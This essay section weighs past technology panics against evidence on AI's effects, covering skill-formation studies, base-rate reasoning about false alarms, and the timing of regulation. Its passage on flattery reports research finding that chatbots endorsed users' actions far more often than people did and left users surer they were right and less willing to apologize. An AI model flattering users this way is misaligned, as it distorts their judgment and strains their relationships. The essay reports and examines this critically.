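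In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with a Python library they did not know. Half of them had an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assisted group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

The gap is about 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few people the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things scored better than those who let it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the better scores may reflect curiosity or experience as much as the method.

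In the best-known study of AI and thinking, Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools while researchers recorded electrical activity in their brains. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain moves together. In the first session, 15 of the 18 people in this group could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups.

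Many news reports presented this as proof that ChatGPT damages the brain, though the researchers had asked journalists to avoid phrases such as "brain rot". Other scientists criticized the small sample, the analysis of the recordings and inconsistencies in how the paper reported its results. Lower brain activity also doesn't show that people have become worse at writing, because someone doing less of the writing will show less of the brain activity that goes with it.

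The team looked for a lasting effect in a fourth session, when people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had practiced without tools, but only 18 people in total came back for the session, too few to distinguish an effect of ChatGPT from ordinary differences between people. The ChatGPT users' trouble quoting their own essays is better evidence, though it shows only that people remember little of what they did not compose.

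Another essay study described in the Stanford review, by Contractor and Reyes, tested ability more directly. American college students who mostly used AI for drafting wrote better essays while they had it, but did no better than others on a later essay without it. This suggests that they had learned nothing extra, though there was no sign that they had lost any ability.

Critics of AI were right that people learn less from work when they let AI do it. The effect is large enough to matter in some studies, such as the 17 percent drop in Turkey, but most of these studies lasted for hours or weeks. The evidence is strongest for beginners, who miss the practice altogether, and much weaker for experts, although stories about deskilling are often about doctors and pilots.

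The predicted mechanism has good support, because changing how the chatbot answered removed the harm in Turkey. The broader claim that AI users lose their ability to think critically remains almost untested. An exam on recently taught algebra measures a particular skill, and someone who fails it can still judge arguments well.

### Flattery and the user's judgment

An assistant can also mislead people who have lost no skill. Someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot gives only one side of it, and a chatbot that tends to agree will confirm that side. Critics predict that ordinary users, without delusions, will come to think they are usually right, apologize less and damage their friendships.

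Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

The team then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. Those who talked to the flattering version became about 25 percent surer, on the team's scale, that they had been right, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

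Both groups talked to an AI, so the experiment can't show how either would compare with people who had talked to nobody. Some of the gap may come from the less flattering version persuading people to apologize. The experiment also did not include friends, who may take a person's side too when they hear only that side of a quarrel.

Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and they were asked once, right after the chat. Someone who feels justified then may still try to make up a few days later. To find out whether flattery damages friendships, researchers would have to give some people a more agreeable assistant and others a less agreeable one for several months, then ask the other person in each quarrel what happened.

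The prediction was right about the direction of the immediate effect, and the effect on willingness to reconcile was modest. It is still unknown whether years of such conversations worsen judgment, which is what critics fear most. Public debate has concentrated on vulnerable users, but these participants were ordinary adults, and the effect remained after the team controlled for age, background and familiarity with AI. The experiment also supports the prediction that flattery causes the effect, since flattery was what differed between the two chatbots.

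Users are unlikely to correct for a chatbot's flattery themselves, because they don't experience it as a problem. Participants rated the flattering chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This supports Østergaard's view that companies make chatbots sycophantic by relying on user feedback.

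## How far past predictions can guide judgments about AI

Nobody knows yet how ten years of flattery from a chatbot would affect a person's judgment. Researchers have studied screens and smartphones in experiments and long-term surveys for more than a decade. But most work on AI consists of single-session studies, one-time surveys and theory, according to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026). People who want an answer sooner often argue that because alarm about novels, radio, comic books and video games proved mistaken, alarm about AI probably will too.

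Discussing children and social media, Techdirt's *Free Speech Experts* says, "Every time, the evidence eventually catches up and the panic looks ridiculous." Gray's *A Brief History of Moral Panics Concerning Kids and Their Chosen Media* calls the campaign to bar children from social media the latest in a long series of such panics. This argument applies to AI only if the remembered alarms are a fair sample of past alarms and were false, and if AI is enough like earlier technologies such as radio.

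### Which alarms people remember

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded gasoline, which then did enormous harm. Past false alarms are evidence that a new alarm is false only if false alarms have been more common than ignored warnings, and he thinks nobody has shown that. Someone who looks for a silly alarm and finds one learns only that at least one exists. A forum user called marcel2 looked for a dataset of past warnings about technology and their outcomes, and concluded that none seems to exist.

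The past predictions that people remember are probably skewed toward false alarms. Mother Jones (2016) points out that people remember the products that became big and forget the ones that critics were right to dismiss, such as the 8-track tape. Radio and novels survived and most people now like them, so the old warnings about them sound absurd. People have probably forgotten the warnings about products that disappeared because their critics were right.

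*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, checked 88 examples of supposedly needless regulation against scientific reviews, though the examples came from health and the environment. Only four met the paper's definition of a false alarm, which required that a government had acted and that scientists later had high confidence (at least 67 percent) that the feared harm did not exist. About a third turned out to be real risks, and for another third the evidence was still unsettled.

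More than four of the 88 fears were false. The list includes the fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which large studies have contradicted, but Hansen and Tickner leave it out of their four because no government restricted the vaccine. Their count shows how often governments overreacted, not how often the public worried about nothing. It also can't supply a rate for psychological fears. But the critics were looking for false alarms, and about a third of the fears they listed were real, which is a good reason to check lists of supposed false alarms case by case.

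### Alarms that came partly true

Whether an old warning about technology was wrong depends on what it predicted. Fear of AI is often compared to the fear of coffee, but Alexander notes that monarchs feared coffeehouses as breeding grounds for revolution, and that people did organize in them before the Glorious and French Revolutions. The blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right*, adds that machines did put textile workers out of work and that books did make educated people less able to recite epic poems. If so, the warning about writing in Plato's *Phaedrus* was right about memorizing, although nobody measured the effect at the time.

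algon33 also thinks the changes were worth it, and that people judge them by values the changes helped to form. Something similar could happen with AI. People in 2060 may write badly without an assistant, as critics predict, and see no more harm in that than most people now see in being unable to recite Homer.

Some alarms look false because people acted on them. In the late 1970s, scientists found that the nitrites used to cure meat could form cancer-causing compounds in the body. Two critics later called this one of the great unfounded scares, but by then the US Department of Agriculture had required bacon makers to use less nitrite and to add a compound that blocks the reaction. According to Hansen and Tickner, nearly all bacon was free of detectable amounts of the cancer-causing compounds within a year of the start of monitoring.

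Some fears about technology fade for reasons other than regulation. Restrictions on comic books did not end youth violence, so the fear of comics must have faded for some other reason. But if AI companies make their chatbots less agreeable and fewer patients turn up with delusions that a chatbot encouraged, someone might well list "AI psychosis" as a silly panic twenty years later, even if the change to the chatbots is what reduced the cases.

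### What a small average leaves out

People who think the fears about social media are exaggerated often cite randomized trials. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, note that surveys often find worrying associations while trials find small, conflicting or no effects. They question reviewers' tendency to trust the trials. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* gives the same reason for doubting the trials as Haidt's side does, that a trial in which one person quits can't show what happens when everyone joins.

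A technology's effects can change as more people use it. The AI and Society Lab at Princeton points out that ten thousand cars let their few owners travel faster, but ten million cause traffic jams. If researchers in 1905 had given cars to a hundred randomly chosen New Yorkers, they would have found shorter journeys and perhaps less horse manure on the streets, but not the suburbs and smog that came with mass ownership. Similarly, a trial of AI companions can't show how people who never use one would be affected if all their friends did.

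A trial's inability to detect large-scale effects is not evidence that such effects exist. When Facebook reached whole colleges at once, the estimated harm was about the same size as the benefit from one person quitting.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 200 of 2,000 new technologies (10 percent) do serious average harm to their users. People raise an alarm about 95 percent of the harmful technologies and 80 percent of the harmless ones, which makes 190 alarms about harmful technologies and 1,440 about harmless ones. Someone who hears an alarm and knows nothing else should put the chance of harm at 190 in 1,630, or about 12 percent.

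In this imaginary world, 88 percent of alarms are false, yet an alarm still raises the chance of harm slightly, from 10 to 12 percent. A long list of false alarms shows that alarm is a poor way of detecting harm, so a new alarm gives little reason to worry. The list gives no reason to think a technology is safer because people are worried about it.

Now suppose researchers test one of the technologies that caused alarm and get a result that half of the harmful ones would produce, but only a tenth of the harmless ones. Of these technologies, 95 harmful and 144 harmless ones would produce that result, so the chance that the tested technology is harmful rises to 95 in 239, or about 40 percent.

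| Chance of harm at the start | After an alarm | After an alarm and the trial result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 6% |
| 10% | 12% | 40% |
| 30% | 34% | 72% |

In every row, the trial affects the answer far more than the alarm does. The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure, and nobody has counted enough cases to know that figure. The "serious average harm" in the example leaves out harms that affect only one user in many thousands.

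Routine optimism should be discounted in the same way. If a tenth of new technologies bring large average benefits, and promoters promise such benefits for 95 percent of those technologies and 80 percent of the rest, a promise also raises the chance of large benefits from 10 percent to about 12 percent. Sal Khan's forecast about AI tutoring deserved about that much weight until trial results were available.

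A warning is stronger evidence when it comes from people who seldom give one. If they worried about only 20 percent of harmless technologies, a warning from them would raise the estimated chance of harm from 10 to 35 percent. In a classic moral panic, outsiders such as politicians and editors condemn a threat. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) observes that the main people warning of catastrophe from AI are instead executives, chief scientists and investors at the companies building it. They know the product better than newspaper columnists do, but warning that it is dangerously powerful also advertises it. Most of these warnings concern large-scale disaster, so they provide little evidence about loneliness or lost skills.

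### Whether AI is different

Unlike a novel, a chatbot answers what its user has just written, adapts to that person, may remember earlier conversations, and is tuned partly on what users like. The Princeton lab expects AI companies to adopt the business model of social media, which would reward them for keeping people talking. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that a companion that expresses fear or suffering can trigger its user's protective instincts.

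Radio's critics were just as sure they faced something new. Orben recounts that Gruenberg, the child study director who warned in 1935 that no lock could keep radio out, considered it worse than any earlier medium. Gruenberg believed this despite also writing that films, cars, telephones and cheap paperbacks had each alarmed parents in much the same way. More recently, Rausch, a researcher who works with Jonathan Haidt, answered a similar comparison between social media and earlier technologies by telling Fortune, "It really is different."

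People say every new technology is different, and sometimes they are right, so the claim is of little use until someone tests whether the new feature changes the effect. Researchers have tested two features of chatbots this way. A warm manner made a chatbot better at reducing loneliness for a while, and flattery made people surer that they had been right in a quarrel. A radio could not have responded to a particular listener's problem with either warmth or flattery. Researchers have hardly begun to test the effects of a chatbot's memory or its adaptation to a user over months.

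Orben recommends studying what a technology allows people to do, because those findings can carry over from one device to the next. By that standard, radio is a poor guide to AI assistants. A programmer who lets an assistant write the code and only checks the result is more like the plant operators Lisanne Bainbridge described, and someone who keeps chatting because an app makes leaving feel unkind is more like a social media user.

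### What the better forecasts had in common

Bainbridge based her forecast on studies of people at work, and it assumed only a short chain of cause and effect. The forecasts that drone crews would become indifferent and that children would become killers had neither advantage. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's forecast about chatbots and delusions falls in between, because he knew the kind of patient he was worried about but had only a hunch about the chatbot.

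With so few successful predictions, any trait they share may be a coincidence. Contact with real users isn't enough to make a prediction reliable. The programmers in METR's study misjudged how AI tools affected their own speed. Robert Kraut's team measured harm in families new to the internet, but the harm soon faded.

Still, the pattern in past predictions gives a rough way to rank claims about AI. Even before anyone had run a trial, the claim "Pupils who let a chatbot do their algebra will do worse on the next algebra exam" deserved more confidence than "AI will destroy critical thinking." The algebra claim specifies a group and an outcome, and it requires only one short causal step.

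### Effects that nobody is looking for

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci thinks early debates about a technology usually focus on the wrong effects. Klenske (2025), in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI*, reports two of her examples. The Catholic Church expected the printing press to help it produce more Latin Bibles and sell more indulgences, but Martin Luther used it to spread his criticism of the Church. People asked whether cars were faster than horses and would frighten them, but the large effects were pollution, demand for oil and the growth of suburbs.

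In *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, the abstract of her NeurIPS keynote to AI researchers, Tufekci argues that AI will do damage by making difficult things easy. People take a well-written essay as proof that a student has thought hard, and a video as proof that something happened. Once anyone can produce either in seconds, neither will serve as proof. In the talk, as Klenske describes it, she said that society may turn to heavy surveillance instead, as some schools already do by filming students while they write.

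If Tufekci is right, loneliness and delusions could turn out to be minor effects of chatbots, and studies that find little of either would not be very reassuring. But she chose examples that suit her argument, much as others choose silly panics to suit theirs. According to the US-UK Fulbright Commission, she said that people "systematically miss the looming impact" of major technologies early on. To show that, she would have to count correct predictions as well as misses, and Bainbridge's would be among the correct ones. Tufekci also admitted to Klenske's audience that she shares humanity's poor record at prediction.

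### Evidence that arrives late

Forecasts would matter less if researchers could measure effects before the product changed. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that evaluated language models. Among those from 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97 percent appeared after the successor's release. Faster journals would not solve the problem, because about 81 percent of the journal articles published after a successor's release had also been received by the journal after it. A finding about an old model may still hold for the new one, but a year-long study of AI companion users is especially vulnerable because the companion may change during the study.

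Orben, who described the cycle of technology panics in 2020, has since argued that science is too slow to protect people. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. An inquest blamed depression and "the negative effects of online content", while scientists were still debating whether such content does harm. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* adds that technology companies took years to give the coroner data about the last months of Molly's life.

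According to a University of Cambridge summary, Orben and Matias want to break a cycle in which companies release products to millions of people and leave safety research to academics, who lack money and data. Good evidence about causes then comes too late for governments to act on, and companies have even less reason to pay for research.

Orben and Matias propose public registries where people can report harms, as they already report polluted rivers. Consumer Reports describes a related "Bad if true" list, on which a suspected harm would move up, down or off as evidence came in. Orben and Matias also propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting to test a remedy. Panels of experts or affected people would set it, and the standard would drop further if a company obstructed research. Researchers could then test a safer design while others were still finding out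 how much harm the old one did.

A registry would work best for rare, severe harms, which trials miss. It would be a poor guide to how common they are, because people report more after a news story and some users would have become ill without a chatbot. A public list of unconfirmed harms might also contribute to another panic.

Lower standards of proof also risk producing conflicting advice. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared the advice of three prominent American bodies on social media and teenagers. Less than 1 percent of the sources overlapped. The Surgeon General's office wanted to limit children's access, while the National Academies thought the evidence did not support conclusions about the whole population and warned against going beyond it. If well-funded bodies can diverge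 this far over a year and a half, quick panels could too. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, want to fix known flaws in this research before the coming wave of studies on AI and children. Researchers could do that and also keep a registry.

### The cost of each mistake

With the invented numbers above, a government that acted on an alarm alone would act needlessly about 88 times in 100. Acting would still do more good than harm on average if the harm it prevented when the alarm was right were more than about seven and a half times the harm it caused when the alarm was wrong (88.3 / 11.7). After the trial result, the harm prevented would need to be only one and a half times the harm caused.

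Measures that take little from users can meet the stricter test. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends that designers preserve users' shared history when they upgrade a companion, and avoid displays of suffering that serve no clear purpose. Users would lose little from either rule even if companions turned out to be harmless. A ban on companions would be much harder to justify on alarm alone, because it would remove a source of comfort and leave some users grieving, as the change to Replika did.

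Acting early can also do harm. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected 12 American soldiers, one of whom died, and the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. Hansen and Tickner report that 40 million people got the vaccine, the epidemic never came, and the program caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the officials who considered this feared they could not distribute it in time.

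The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* observes that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and easy to see, while the costs of doing nothing are spread out and come later. This could lead governments to wait too long. With children's media, the pressure may be to act too soon, since politicians can win headlines by opposing a new technology, as Orben notes, and the children who would have enjoyed it can't vote.

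Waiting creates another problem, which Orben takes from the technology theorist David Collingridge. By the time a technology's harms are clear, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that acting early is the greater danger, because laws written for one technology lock in early designs and favor large companies, which help shape the rules. He also argues that general laws against fraud and negligence already cover most harms. The states suing OpenAI, for example, are using consumer protection law. But a lawsuit normally comes after someone has been hurt, and showing that a chatbot caused the injury requires the kind of evidence that researchers are slow to produce.

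A government can introduce a rule in a few randomly chosen regions some months before the rest. Researchers can then see whether the rule works, and fewer people are harmed if it is a mistake. Australia's age limit for social media took effect everywhere on the same day, so researchers there could not compare regions with and without it.
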